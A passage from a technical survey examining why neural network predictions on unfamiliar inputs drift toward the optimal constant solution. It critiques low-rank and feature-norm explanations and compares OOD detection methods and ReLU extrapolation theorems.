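|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 3.45 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.01 | 2.01 |

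Only the third column tends to 0, and it depends on the misplaced factor. With the factor in its original position, the remainder tends to 1 if the proof keeps the "minus one" and to √2 (about 1.41) if it doesn't.

The two-neuron network shows why a stable rank of 2 is too high for this proof. Positive examples travel through one neuron and negative examples through the other, and the identity matrix passes both at full strength. If the main direction of a layer is the first neuron, the negative training examples have no component along it, yet their outputs are as large as those of the positive ones. (The theorem claims only that some suitable direction exists. The diagonal between the two neurons would do in this example, because no non-negative feature other than zero is orthogonal to it, but the proof doesn't use that direction.)

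The proof also goes from an average over layers to a claim about every layer, which doesn't follow. An average ratio of 0.71 allows some layers to have much higher stable rank than others. The stronger bound that Kang and colleagues claim allows this too. With their constant equal to 1, the average ratio is at least about 1 − 1/(2L). If all the other layers have rank one, a single layer can still have a ratio of a half, and hence a stable rank of 4.

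### Does training find the smallest network?

The low-rank result applies to a global optimum of the minimum-norm problem, but gradient flow is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point. Kang and colleagues note that every global optimum satisfies the stationarity conditions. The theorem depends on the converse, that every stationary point is a global optimum, and their lemma assumes this by requiring that training converge to the global optimum.

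Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, examined when the converse holds. In fully connected linear networks of any depth, gradient flow converges in direction to a global optimum of the margin maximization problem. In fully connected ReLU networks with two layers, it may not converge even to a local optimum. They constructed a training set on which this failure occurs with positive probability over the random initial weights. One hidden neuron's weights stay constant while another's grow without limit, so the first neuron's weights approach zero once we divide all the weights by their overall norm.

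In the two-layer case, the stationary point is a local optimum, although possibly not a global one, if every training example gives every hidden neuron a non-zero input and no weights are shared. Vardi and colleagues found that these conditions don't guarantee a local optimum for deeper ReLU networks. A network that doesn't reach the optimum may still have low rank, but the theorem no longer implies that it does.

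Timor and colleagues also found that training shallow networks doesn't always minimise rank. They studied a two-layer network with two hidden neurons, trained with squared error on two examples whose inputs are more than 90 degrees apart. The first layer could have rank one and still fit the data, but whenever gradient flow starts from small weights and reaches zero loss, that layer ends with rank two. In a simulation, 79 of 288 runs reached negligible loss, and none of these came close to a low-rank solution. This doesn't contradict their positive results, which are for much deeper networks.

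### Do unfamiliar features leave the special directions?

Theorem 4.1 applies when unfamiliar features have little overlap with the special directions, but it doesn't show why the overlap would be small. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that it is. Their measurements support this in real networks, but they don't derive it for the simplified network.

The proof also assumes a stricter condition than the informal explanation requires. In the explanation, an unfamiliar feature points away from the directions that the next weight matrix responds to, so the next layer's output is small. The proof instead uses the directions in which layer j produces its output. Before the ReLU, a rank-one matrix produces the same direction for every input, up to sign, so if the layer's output has almost no component along that direction, the output is close to zero. The theorem's condition therefore amounts to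 little more than assuming that the signal is already small at layer j, and the bound on the later layers implies that it stays small.

*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* shows that in deep linear networks, each normalized weight matrix converges to the form v_j v_{j−1}ᵀ, where the v's are unit vectors. Layer j then produces its output along v_j, the direction that the next layer responds to. The network becomes a chain of rank-one linear layers, which can't explain why the signal of unfamiliar inputs keeps weakening in later layers.

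### Other explanations of low rank

The mechanism requires low-rank weights, which can arise without margin maximization. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2021 that depth itself favours low-rank solutions. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022), by Tomer Galanti and colleagues, attributes low rank to the combination of weight decay and stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small batch of examples at a time.

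In a rough version of that argument, the gradient from one example changes the weight matrix of a fully connected layer by a rank-one matrix, so a small batch changes it by a low-rank matrix. Weight decay gradually shrinks old updates, at a rate that depends on the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient, so the weights are mostly a sum of recent updates. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, an update takes about 92,000 steps to shrink to 1 per cent of its original size. A sum of that many rank-one matrices can have full rank in any ordinary layer, so counting updates does not by itself guarantee low rank at these settings.

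*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) finds that the softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax, also influences the solution a network learns. In VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a higher temperature led to solutions of lower rank. The rank fell early in training, and most of the paper's models never classified all their training examples correctly. The margin theory applies only to models that have done so, which means it can't explain this result.

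Several of these accounts could be right about different networks. They also suggest that trained networks don't reach the optimum the theorem assumes. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024) studies a model in which the last few layers are real ReLU layers and the features entering them are free variables. With enough classes and layers, a lower-rank solution beats neural collapse, the arrangement of class means that Papyan and colleagues observed. For odd numbers of classes, this holds with at least 17 classes and four layers, or at least 11 classes and five or more layers. If real networks still show neural collapse, as the title implies, their training isn't reaching the lowest-rank optimum.

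Low stable rank also doesn't determine how much an unfamiliar feature shrinks. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) points out that stable rank depends mostly on the largest singular value. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.1 has a stable rank of 2, the same as diag(1, 1). The first matrix shortens any feature perpendicular to its main direction by 90 per cent, while diag(1, 1) preserves the length of a feature that moves from one of its directions to the other. In the paper's synthetic experiments, networks whose representations collapsed to almost one dimension tended to be ones that failed to train. This suggests that the rank-one limit is a poor model of a network that works well, although the paper measures the rank of representations and the theorem concerns weights.

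### Results about the unfamiliar inputs themselves

The theory of Kang and colleagues reaches unfamiliar inputs through the weights. Two results from 2025 address them more directly.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that the output of an infinitely wide, fully connected network trained to convergence stays bounded however far the input is from the training data, provided the network has at least one layer normalization. On toy problems, the paper shows standard networks without layer normalization "exploding" outside the training range. Boundedness is a weaker property than reversion to the OCS, because a bounded output need not approach the OCS or any other constant. The result also does not bound the features.

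Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) come closest to a theorem about small features in *Heads collapse, features stay*. They study continual learning, in which a network trains on a sequence of tasks, and treat classes from earlier tasks as out-of-distribution once the network no longer trains on them. They assume that neural collapse has set in by some step t₀. The head then responds only to S, the space spanned by the centred class means of the current training data.

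The loss reaches the features through the head, so it can only push them within S. Nothing in the loss maintains the component outside S, and weight decay shrinks it. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the theorem gives the mean feature of an out-of-distribution class at step t as

mean feature = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) × (its component outside S at step t₀)

Any positive weight decay therefore sends the mean to zero. At the settings used above, it halves about every 13,900 steps.

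The formula treats the feature as proportional to the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, a feature that has passed through ℓ layers is proportional to the ℓ-th power of the weights' scale, so weight decay multiplies the feature by (1 − ηλ)^ℓ at each step. With 20 layers, the mean would halve about every 690 steps. The conclusion still holds, and the decay is faster than stated.

A more serious problem is a gap in the proof. The argument that the loss does not change the component outside S covers only the features of training inputs, but the theorem applies it to other inputs too. An update that moves training features only within S may still move an unfamiliar input's features outside it.

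The definition of out-of-distribution also assumes much of what one would like to prove. A class counts as out-of-distribution if its mean feature has no component in S. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that, under neural collapse and with a head without bias, a class meets this definition if and only if its average output is an even split. So the theorem assumes that the average prediction is the OCS for balanced classes and derives a small mean feature from that. In support of the definition, they found that on CIFAR-100 the class means from past and future tasks had projections of almost zero length onto S.

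A mean of zero doesn't make the individual features small. If half the inputs of a class have the feature (5, 0) and the other half (−5, 0), the mean is zero but every feature has norm 5. The theorem allows this because its variance formula has a term proportional to β, the squared length of the centred class means of the training data, and this term can be nonzero. When both features lie in S, the network can be confident about each input while its average prediction is an even split.

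The theorem also covers new or forgotten classes, whereas Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is about familiar classes whose inputs have changed. The mean feature of slightly blurred cats still points largely toward the class mean for cats, so these inputs aren't out-of-distribution by this definition, and the theorem doesn't bound their features.

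## Does the drift explain small feature norms, or the reverse?

Small features and constant predictions tend to occur together on unfamiliar inputs, but this doesn't show which explains the other. Kang and colleagues explain the constant predictions by the small features, which leave the biases to determine the output. Lanzillotta and colleagues reason in the other direction, arguing that if a class's average prediction is an even split, its mean feature shrinks as training continues.

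A trained network computes the feature before the prediction, so the prediction can't influence the feature of the same input. Outputs can shape features only during training, when the gradient of the loss passes back through the head to the earlier layers.

### What a reverse explanation would need

The loss covers only the training examples, which are all familiar, so training doesn't reward the network for giving unfamiliar inputs the constant prediction. The drift could explain the small norms only if training did reward this and the network produced that prediction by shortening the features of those inputs. Kang and colleagues' explanation relies on this lack of training pressure on unfamiliar inputs.

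Some training procedures, such as Outlier Exposure, explicitly train the network to give every class equal probability on outlier images. Any shortening of the features is then a consequence of that target. Kang and colleagues found the drift in networks trained without such images.

Ambiguous training examples could supply a weaker pressure toward the OCS. Suppose that 100 training photographs are completely black, with 50 labeled class 1, 30 class 2 and 20 class 3. The network can't tell these photographs apart, so the prediction that minimizes their loss is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the whole training set has the same mix of labels, this prediction is the OCS, and the network might also make it for very dark or blurred images. Ambiguous examples are unlikely to explain much of the drift on rotated digits, which are as sharp as upright ones. One could test this explanation by removing ambiguous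 examples from the training set and checking whether the drift weakens.

Weight decay also affects unfamiliar inputs, but it acts on the features first. In the theorem of Lanzillotta and colleagues, weight decay causes the shrinking, and the even split only identifies the classes affected.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap" in which classifiers tend to confuse new classes with similar familiar ones at high confidence. If training taught networks a general rule to hedge on anything unknown, they would hedge on these classes too. *Position*, which criticizes the use of classifiers for OOD detection, argues there is no simple fix, because training only on familiar classes doesn't teach a classifier to recognize unfamiliar inputs. One of its examples is a cat–dog classifier that confidently misclassifies an airplane.

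A third possibility is based on the early constant phase that Rubruck and colleagues observed. The feature and prediction for an unfamiliar input might stay close to their values in that phase while training changes those for familiar inputs. The small norm and the drift would then both occur because training had little effect on the network's response to the unfamiliar input.

### How norm and prediction can separate

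The direction of explanation matters because a small feature norm and a constant prediction are different things. The toy head output the OCS for features of norm 7, and a network that has undergone neural collapse can also do so when the feature norm is not small.

In an example network with three equally common classes, the mean features are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and the overall mean is (1, 1, 1). The head's rows are the class means minus the overall mean, (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), and the biases are zero. A feature at the first class mean gives the logits (6, −3, −3) and a confident prediction. Any multiple of the overall mean gives the logits (0, 0, 0), because each row sums to zero. The feature (10, 10, 10) is almost six times as long as a class mean, yet the network gives each class a probability of one third, which is the OCS.

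A feature with a small norm can also give a confident prediction. Suppose 90 per cent of the training labels belong to one class and 10 per cent to another, and the biases encode the OCS, so b = (2.20, 0). A feature close to zero then gives the common class a probability of about 90 per cent. A detector that flags low confidence misses this input, but one that flags small feature norms catches it. The table uses thresholds of 80 per cent for the top probability and 1.5 for the norm.

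| Training classes | Feature | Norm | Prediction | Norm detector | Confidence detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, equally common | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | More than 99.9% for class 1 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Three, equally common | (10, 10, 10) | 17.3 | 33% for each class | Accepts | Flags |
| Two, 90% and 10% | Close to zero | Close to 0 | 90% and 10% | Flags | Accepts |

Measuring how far the prediction is from the label marginal, as Jiang and colleagues do, would detect both unfamiliar inputs. It would also flag a familiar input that is truly ambiguous, if the network predicts the class frequencies for it.

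The set of long features with an uncertain prediction can be very large. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate its dimension in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*. An evenly split prediction requires equal logits for all C classes, which puts C − 1 linear conditions on the feature's m entries. The solutions therefore form a flat subspace of dimension m − C + 1. In the three-class example, this is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, the line through the overall mean. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 entries and ten classes, it is 503.

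The head does not force the norms of unfamiliar features down, so something in the earlier layers must cause the small norms that researchers observe in ordinary networks.

### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, look for that explanation in the individual entries of the feature vector, each of which they regard as a detector for some pattern in the image. An object from a new class contains fewer of the patterns the network learned to detect, so fewer entries become active, and both the feature norm and the largest logit fall. They propose that out-of-distribution detection methods based on the largest logit work mainly because they respond to the absence of familiar patterns, rather than the presence of anything new.

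In one test, a DenseNet (a convolutional network) was trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from these classes had on average about 10 feature entries with an activation above 1, and images from the other four classes had about 6. If all active entries were equally large and the others negligible, this difference alone would make the feature norm 23 per cent smaller for the other four classes.

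Dietterich and Guyer's main experiment used photographs from the PASCAL dataset, which outlines each object. They trained a network on eight classes and used seven others as new classes. To find which entries of the feature vector respond to the object instead of the background, they blurred only the object and recorded which activations changed. They then measured each entry's contribution to the largest logit in 857 images of new classes. Entries that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for virtually all the variation in the detector's novelty scores. In the image with the lowest largest logit, the total shortfall relative to familiar images was 7.5, of which these entries accounted for 6.2.

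In the same experiment, the pattern did not hold for the new-class images that the detector scored as most familiar, where these entries contributed more to the logit than they did on average in familiar images. The largest logit separated new from familiar classes with an AUROC of only 67 per cent. Many objects from new classes evidently have enough familiar parts to produce a strong signal.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested predictions of the idea that detection relies on missing features. If it does, a familiar object should look new when something hides it. When they blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC fell to 54 per cent, close to guessing. Training on more classes should also supply more specific detectors. On CIFAR-100, adding 80 extra classes to a network's ten raised the AUROC for new classes from 76 to 89 per cent.

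Their third prediction was that the largest logit would work better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature lies from the nearest class mean relative to the spread of the training features. On the CIFAR-10 split, the largest logit had an AUROC of 88 per cent and the Mahalanobis distance 60. This result doesn't hold in general. In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave a CIFAR-10 network photographs of house numbers and obtained 99 per cent with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 90 for the maximum softmax probability. They combined distances from several layers, and house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs even in simple visual statistics. Early layers may therefore respond to new features in an image even when the last hidden layer mostly reflects the absence of familiar ones.

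### Features that never left their starting point

Huang and colleagues develop the idea that training barely moves the features of unfamiliar inputs. They found that at random initialization, the features of all inputs cluster near one point, F\*. Training then moves the features of familiar inputs away from it. When they trained a LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits, the features of digits and clothing images were indistinguishable at first but quickly separated.

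Their explanation follows from gradient descent. Let F(x) be the feature of an input x, and let xₘ be the training examples. A training step changes the weights, which also moves the feature of every other input:

dF(x)/dt = −Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) ∂L/∂F(xₘ)

Θ(x, xₘ) is the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the features of x and xₘ with respect to the weights. It measures how much a weight update from training on xₘ also changes the feature of x. If Θ(x, xₘ) is small for every training example xₘ, the feature of x barely changes.

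The simplest case is a single linear layer, F(x) = Vx, where Θ(x, xₘ) reduces to the dot product x·xₘ. Gradient updates don't change the feature of an input orthogonal to every training input, so without weight decay it keeps its initial value V₀x. The subspace mechanism of Kang and colleagues relies on the same fact. But V₀x can be far from zero, so only weight decay guarantees that the feature shrinks toward the origin.

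Huang and colleagues suggest that, for inputs of bounded norm, Θ may shrink with distance from the training data, as common similarity measures do. The bound matters because in a ReLU network without biases, doubling an input doubles both its feature and Θ(x, xₘ), so the output on an unfamiliar input with a large norm may change a lot during training.

They estimate F\* by averaging the trained network's features for uniform noise, and detect unfamiliar inputs by their distance from it. For a face-recognition network, this distance separated web photographs of celebrities, the training domain, from lower-quality video captures with an AUROC of 87 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the maximum softmax probability. The score combines several layers, with weights tuned on validation data that included unfamiliar images, so this result is only indirect evidence about the last hidden layer.

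Staying near F\* doesn't by itself lead to the OCS. For a linear head trained with squared error, the bias satisfies b = ȳ − Wφ̄, so the prediction at F\* is

WF\* + b = ȳ + W(F\* − φ̄)

This equals the mean label only if the head responds equally to F\* and to the mean training feature φ̄. In the earlier example with training features 1 and 3, the mean label is 4. If both features started at 2 and moved apart, then F\* = φ̄ = 2. An input whose feature stayed at 2 would get the prediction 4, which is the OCS, and its feature norm would equal the average norm of the training features. If F\* were 0, the norm would be as small as possible, but the prediction would be 1. So in an account based on starting points, drift to the OCS and small norms can each occur without the other.

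### Null spaces and filters

*Don't forget the nullspace!* (Idnani, Madan and colleagues, 2023) also traces failures on new domains to features in the null space, and reports such failures on five image datasets, including rotated digits and ImageNet-R. They found that projecting intermediate features onto the directions that give the best training accuracy consistently improved performance on the new domains.

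Removing a component in the next layer's null space can't change that layer's output, so the gain from projection implies that the discarded directions affected the output in some other way, possibly through normalization. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the unfamiliar feature (0.6, 0.8) has a useful component of 0.6. If the network rescales each feature to length 1, the useful component stays at 0.6 without projection, but becomes 1 if a projection first removes the second entry. The unused component weakened the signal by taking up part of the fixed length. The null-space account implies that predictions on new domains will be poor, but predicting what they move toward also requires claim B, that the biases encode the OCS.

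Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, asked why softmax confidence works as well as it does on unfamiliar images. They compared a deep network to a filter that keeps only the features that distinguish the training classes. A convolutional filter responds most strongly when its input matches its weights, so unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker activations, or familiar activations in unusual combinations. In ResNet-18 networks, unfamiliar images tended to have both a lower feature norm and a lower cosine between the feature and the best-matching class weights.

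These two quantities determine the logits when the biases are zero:

logit of class i = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖φ‖ cos θᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight vector of class i and θᵢ is its angle to the feature φ. Shortening the feature has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature, which makes any prediction less certain. Poorer alignment between the feature and the class weights reduces confidence reliably only if those weights are well arranged. Pearce and colleagues show that, for balanced classes, the arrangement that minimizes a regularized cross-entropy loss has zero biases and evenly spread weight vectors of equal length, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two. Trained networks came fairly close to this arrangement.

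To test whether this arrangement matters, they froze the head of a small network in several configurations and trained the remaining layers on three MNIST classes. All versions reached about 99.5 per cent accuracy, but only the version with the optimal arrangement and the one with a trainable head reached a high AUROC on clothing images. The arrangement of the head therefore affects how well confidence separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, even when accuracy is the same. The frozen heads also changed how the other layers trained, so this experiment doesn't show whether the features of the clothing images became longer or only changed direction.

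The temperature analogy fails when the biases are not zero, as the 90/10 example shows. Pearce and colleagues' argument therefore explains reversion to the OCS only when the classes are balanced.

Park and colleagues (2023) interpret the norm as the confidence of a classifier hidden in the layer. In a simple version of this idea, the hidden classifier has one class for every direction. The dot product of a feature with a unit vector is largest when the two point the same way, and it then equals the feature's norm, so the norm is the hidden classifier's largest logit. Because these classes aren't the training classes, a large norm shows only that the input strongly matches some direction, not that the real head responds to it. For example, the hidden classifier is highly confident on the feature (10, 10, 10), although the real one has no confidence.

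### What the origin of feature space means

Several of these accounts place unfamiliar features near the "centre" of feature space, which can mean the origin, the overall mean of the training features, or F\*. Dietterich and Guyer collect plots in which new classes appear in the middle, between clusters of familiar ones. The plots come from methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which compress many dimensions into two and don't show where the origin is.

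The overall mean is often closer to the origin than the class means are, because averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. If C equally common classes have orthogonal means of length r, the overall mean has length r/√C, which is about a third of r for ten classes. An input that weakly activates the features of every class would therefore be near the overall mean and have a small norm, even though its signal had not vanished.

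The position of the origin is also partly a convention. In the earlier example, subtracting 2 from every feature and adjusting the bias left the predictions unchanged. In a ReLU layer, the origin has a natural meaning as the point where no unit is active, which is why the familiarity account predicts small norms in such layers. The origin has less meaning after a normalization layer or an activation function that can output negative values.

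Ding and colleagues found that networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy place the features of unfamiliar inputs near the origin, which they call "origin collapse". To plot the features directly, without a method such as t-SNE, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with only two units in its last hidden layer. Features of house-number photographs clustered near the origin.

The two-entry network is weaker evidence than it looks. Predicting equal probabilities for ten classes puts nine conditions on the feature, and if the biases are zero, a feature with two entries can meet them all only at the origin. The network therefore has to map house numbers there if it is uncertain about them. In the usual 512 dimensions, a 503-dimensional subspace meets the conditions, so the two-entry network can't show whether uncertain inputs would still map to the origin if other features also gave equal probabilities.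 Measurements on ordinary networks, such as those of Pearce and colleagues, don't have this problem.

Ding and colleagues argue that a method called LogitNorm strengthens the collapse. LogitNorm divides the logits by their norm during training to prevent overconfidence. They support the argument with the bounds

σ_min ‖φ‖ − ‖b‖ ≤ ‖f‖ ≤ σ_max ‖φ‖ + ‖b‖

where f is the vector of logits, and σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the head's weights. Dividing by the norm of the logits would then be much like dividing by the distance of the feature from the origin. However, the lower bound is empty whenever the feature has more entries than there are classes. A long feature orthogonal to all the class weights gives ‖f‖ = ‖b‖, so σ_min must be zero for the bound to hold for every feature. They did observe that the two norms were roughly proportional in trained networks,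 which suggests that the features of real images mostly avoid such directions.

The bias norms they report, between 0.05 and 0.35, also bear on claim B. Two entries of a vector of norm 0.35 can differ by at most about 0.49, so when the signal is zero, no class can be more than about 1.6 times as probable as another. This near-even split is expected for datasets with roughly balanced classes. Biases that encode a 90/10 split need a norm of at least 1.55.

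Their alternative, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from the feature to the decision boundaries between the predicted class and the others. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the maximum softmax probability as the score, it improved on both other losses:

| Training loss | AUROC, similar unfamiliar images | AUROC, very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.0 | 85.2 |
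| LogitNorm | 74.6 | 91.5 |
| ELogitNorm | 76.9 | 93.2 |

These results don't show that the origin attracts features. If the biases are zero, doubling a feature doubles its logits, their norm and its distance to every decision boundary. Both losses are therefore the same for short and long features in the same direction, so any difference in feature length must arise indirectly, for instance through weight decay or effects on feature direction.

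Distance to the boundaries is the better guide to uncertainty, but it doesn't measure distance to the OCS when some classes are more common than others. In the 90/10 example, the boundary is where the two classes get 50 per cent each, and a zero feature lies well inside the common class's region.

### Which experiments would tell the accounts apart

Most of the accounts are compatible because they describe the same computation. A unit's input signal is the dot product of its weights with the previous layer's feature. Dietterich and Guyer, like Pearce and colleagues, propose that this signal is weak when the feature lacks the pattern the unit detects. Geometrically, such a feature points away from the directions to which the weights respond. This is the mechanism of Kang and colleagues, and the null-space account is its extreme case.

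The accounts differ more clearly on whether unfamiliar features shrink or merely fail to grow. Kang and colleagues measured the signal of unfamiliar inputs relative to that of training inputs after training, and this ratio would fall either way. One could distinguish the two cases by recording the features of the same unfamiliar inputs throughout training in a network without biases, whose model constants are zero but whose initial features are not. If the features stay near their initial values without weight decay, Huang and colleagues are right about the cause. If they shrink anyway, the changing weights must be suppressing them.

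It is also unclear how much of the drift comes from the length of the last feature and how much from its direction. One could test this by stretching each unfamiliar feature to the typical familiar length and passing it to the unchanged head. In the three-class example, the short feature (0.3, 0, 0) gives class 1 a probability of 55 per cent. Stretched to norm 3, it gives more than 99.9 per cent, so the uncertainty came from its short length. The feature (1.1, 1, 1) gives class 1 a probability of 40 per cent before stretching and only 45 per cent after, because its direction is nearly that of the overall mean. Since Pearce and colleagues found that both length and alignment tend to fall, both kinds of input probably occur in real networks.

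Images that show a familiar object next to a new one could test whether the drift comes from missing familiar features or from the presence of something new. Dietterich and Guyer predict, but do not test, that the familiar object will activate its usual features, so the largest logit will stay high and the new object will go undetected. The mechanism of Kang and colleagues implies the same result if the new object adds activity only in directions that the weights filter out. The total feature norm would then rise, the share of it in the top singular directions would fall, and the model's output would stay confident. If the output moved toward the OCS instead, the new object would have to be interfering with the familiar signal, and a shortage of familiar features could not explain the drift.

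## When does the pattern break?

Predictions revert to the OCS only if an unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal in the network than a familiar one does, but some unfamiliar inputs produce a stronger signal. Kang and colleagues report two such cases in an appendix, and other researchers have found or predicted more.

### Adversarial digits and noisy faces

The first case is an MNIST digit classifier trained with cross-entropy. Kang and colleagues altered the test digits with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The altered digits were less like the training data than ordinary test digits, but the classifier's predictions on them were farther from the OCS, and their features were larger at every layer. Claims A (features shrink) and C (predictions approach the OCS) therefore fail here. The result doesn't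 test claim B (the biases encode the OCS), because the attack changes only the input.

A single linear unit shows how a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose the unit has one weight for each of the 784 pixels, and every weight is 1 or −1. If each pixel changes by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the unit's input shifts by about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If each pixel changes by 0.1 with the same sign as its weight, the changes add up to 78.4. This fits Kang and colleagues' conjecture that the attack aligns the digits' features with the weights.

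An adversarial attack is designed to raise the loss, not to produce large features. Suppose a classifier with two equally common classes gives the correct class log-odds of 4, or a probability of 98 per cent. A moderate attack that lowers the log-odds to 0 produces an even split, which is exactly the optimal constant solution (OCS). A stronger attack that lowers them to −6 makes the network 99.8 per cent confident in the wrong class. The divergence from the OCS is 0.60 before the attack, 0 after the moderate one and 0.68 after the stronger one. Adversarial inputs therefore end up farther from the OCS than the original inputs only if the attack pushes them well past the decision boundary.

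The second case is the network that predicts age from UTKFace photographs. Kang and colleagues added impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. As they added more, the network predicted higher ages, its predictions moved away from the OCS, and the features in one internal layer grew. Blurring the faces shrank the features in that layer.

Kang and colleagues are not sure why the two corruptions have different effects. They guess that the network learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy faces contain an exaggerated version of a pattern the network has learned, and Dietterich and Guyer's account, in which signals weaken when familiar patterns are missing, would also predict a strong response.

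Splitting the faces by age would test the guess. In the earlier example, the OCS has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 19, and the network predicts with a standard deviation of 5. The divergence from the OCS rises from 0.86 to 1.43 if noise raises a predicted age from 40 to 60, but falls from 1.43 to 0.86 if noise raises it from 20 to 40. Noise that mimics wrinkles should therefore move predictions for older faces away from the OCS and, at first, bring predictions for younger ones closer, a difference hidden by averaging over all ages.

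The effect of a corruption seems to depend more on whether it excites something the network has learned than on how large it is. A simpler explanation would be that impulse noise adds contrast. If the pixels of a photograph typically deviate by 0.1 from mid-grey, on a scale from 0 to 1, turning a tenth of them black or white more than triples the variance, from 0.01 to 0.034. But noise usually raises the variance of CIFAR-10 photographs too, and the signal in the later layers fell for those.

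### Far from the data in a straight line

In theory, the pattern fails more generally for very large inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU classifiers become certain far from the origin in almost every direction.

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides. Inside each region, the logits are an affine function of the input:

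f(x) = Vx + a

Within each convex region, the logits are Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a depend on the region. This holds for fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. There are finitely many regions, so as an input x is scaled by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. The logits there are αVx + a. The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed, so the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit and the top softmax probability tends to 1.

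The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this unless its output is constant. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't help, because they still grow without limit.

They contrast this with radial basis function networks, which have a built-in decay that ReLU networks lack. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training input xₗ. Every term vanishes far from the training data, so all the logits tend to zero and the prediction tends to an even split. Hein and colleagues calculate that with ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, any input at least 2.2 away from every training input gets a probability between 9 and 11 per cent for each class. The formula has no biases, so the prediction reverts to an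 even split even when some classes are more common than others.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a counterpart for regression. Their theorem covers an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network trained on squared error with infinitely small steps. For an input at distance t from the origin in direction v, moving a further distance h that way changes the prediction by almost β_v·h, where β_v is a constant slope for that direction. The error in the slope falls in proportion to 1/t.

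A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so it eventually becomes linear, but this could happen very far from the data. To see where it happens, Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained networks outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, so the networks became linear almost as soon as the training data ended. This held across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes.

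A linear prediction approaches a constant only if its slope is zero, and even then the constant may not be the mean label. The most relevant of their test functions is a sum of cosines of the inputs. Its values stay in the same range however large the inputs become, so labels far from the training data resemble the training labels, as the hypothesis of Kang and colleagues assumes. A linear prediction with a nonzero slope leaves that range as the inputs grow.

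For other functions, a network must leave the OCS to extrapolate correctly. A linear function, for example, differs from the mean label at most distant points. Xu and colleagues proved that in the same idealized setting, networks learn a linear function correctly everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. With d input features, as few as 2d examples are enough, one at each end of every axis. Extrapolation failed when they restricted some features to positive values or held one constant.

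### Scaling an input and turning it

These theorems don't contradict the measurements of Kang and colleagues, because the two concern different kinds of change. A network with two inputs makes this clear. Suppose 80 per cent of the training examples belong to class A and 20 per cent to class B, and the network responds only to its first input x₁:

log-odds of class A = ln 4 − 6x₁

With x₁ = 0, the bias ln 4 gives class A a probability of 80 per cent, which is the OCS. The input (1, 0) is a familiar one from class B. We can make it unfamiliar by scaling it up, turning it toward the second axis, or both.

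| Input | Norm | x₁ | Probability of class B | Divergence from the OCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 1 | 99% | 1.54 |
| Scaled by 2 | 2 | 2 | 99.998% | 1.61 |
| Turned by 60° | 1 | 0.5 | 83% | 0.93 |
| Turned by 80° | 1 | 0.17 | 41% | 0.12 |
| Turned by 90° | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Turned by 80° and scaled by 10 | 10 | 1.74 | 99.99% | 1.61 |

Scaling up the input multiplies the signal 6x₁ but does not change the bias, so the bias soon becomes negligible. Rotating the input without changing its size weakens the signal until the bias dominates. In the last row, which combines both changes, an input that barely affects the output at normal size gives a confident prediction when it is ten times larger. The prediction stays at the OCS at every size only if the input is at exactly 90 degrees, a rare exception that the theorem of Hein and colleagues allows.

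A signal's size can also determine whether it survives many layers. In the earlier chain, where each layer multiplies a number by 1.25, subtracts 0.25 and applies ReLU, a signal of 0.6 fell to zero after five layers. A signal of 1.2 grows to 1.61 over the same five layers.

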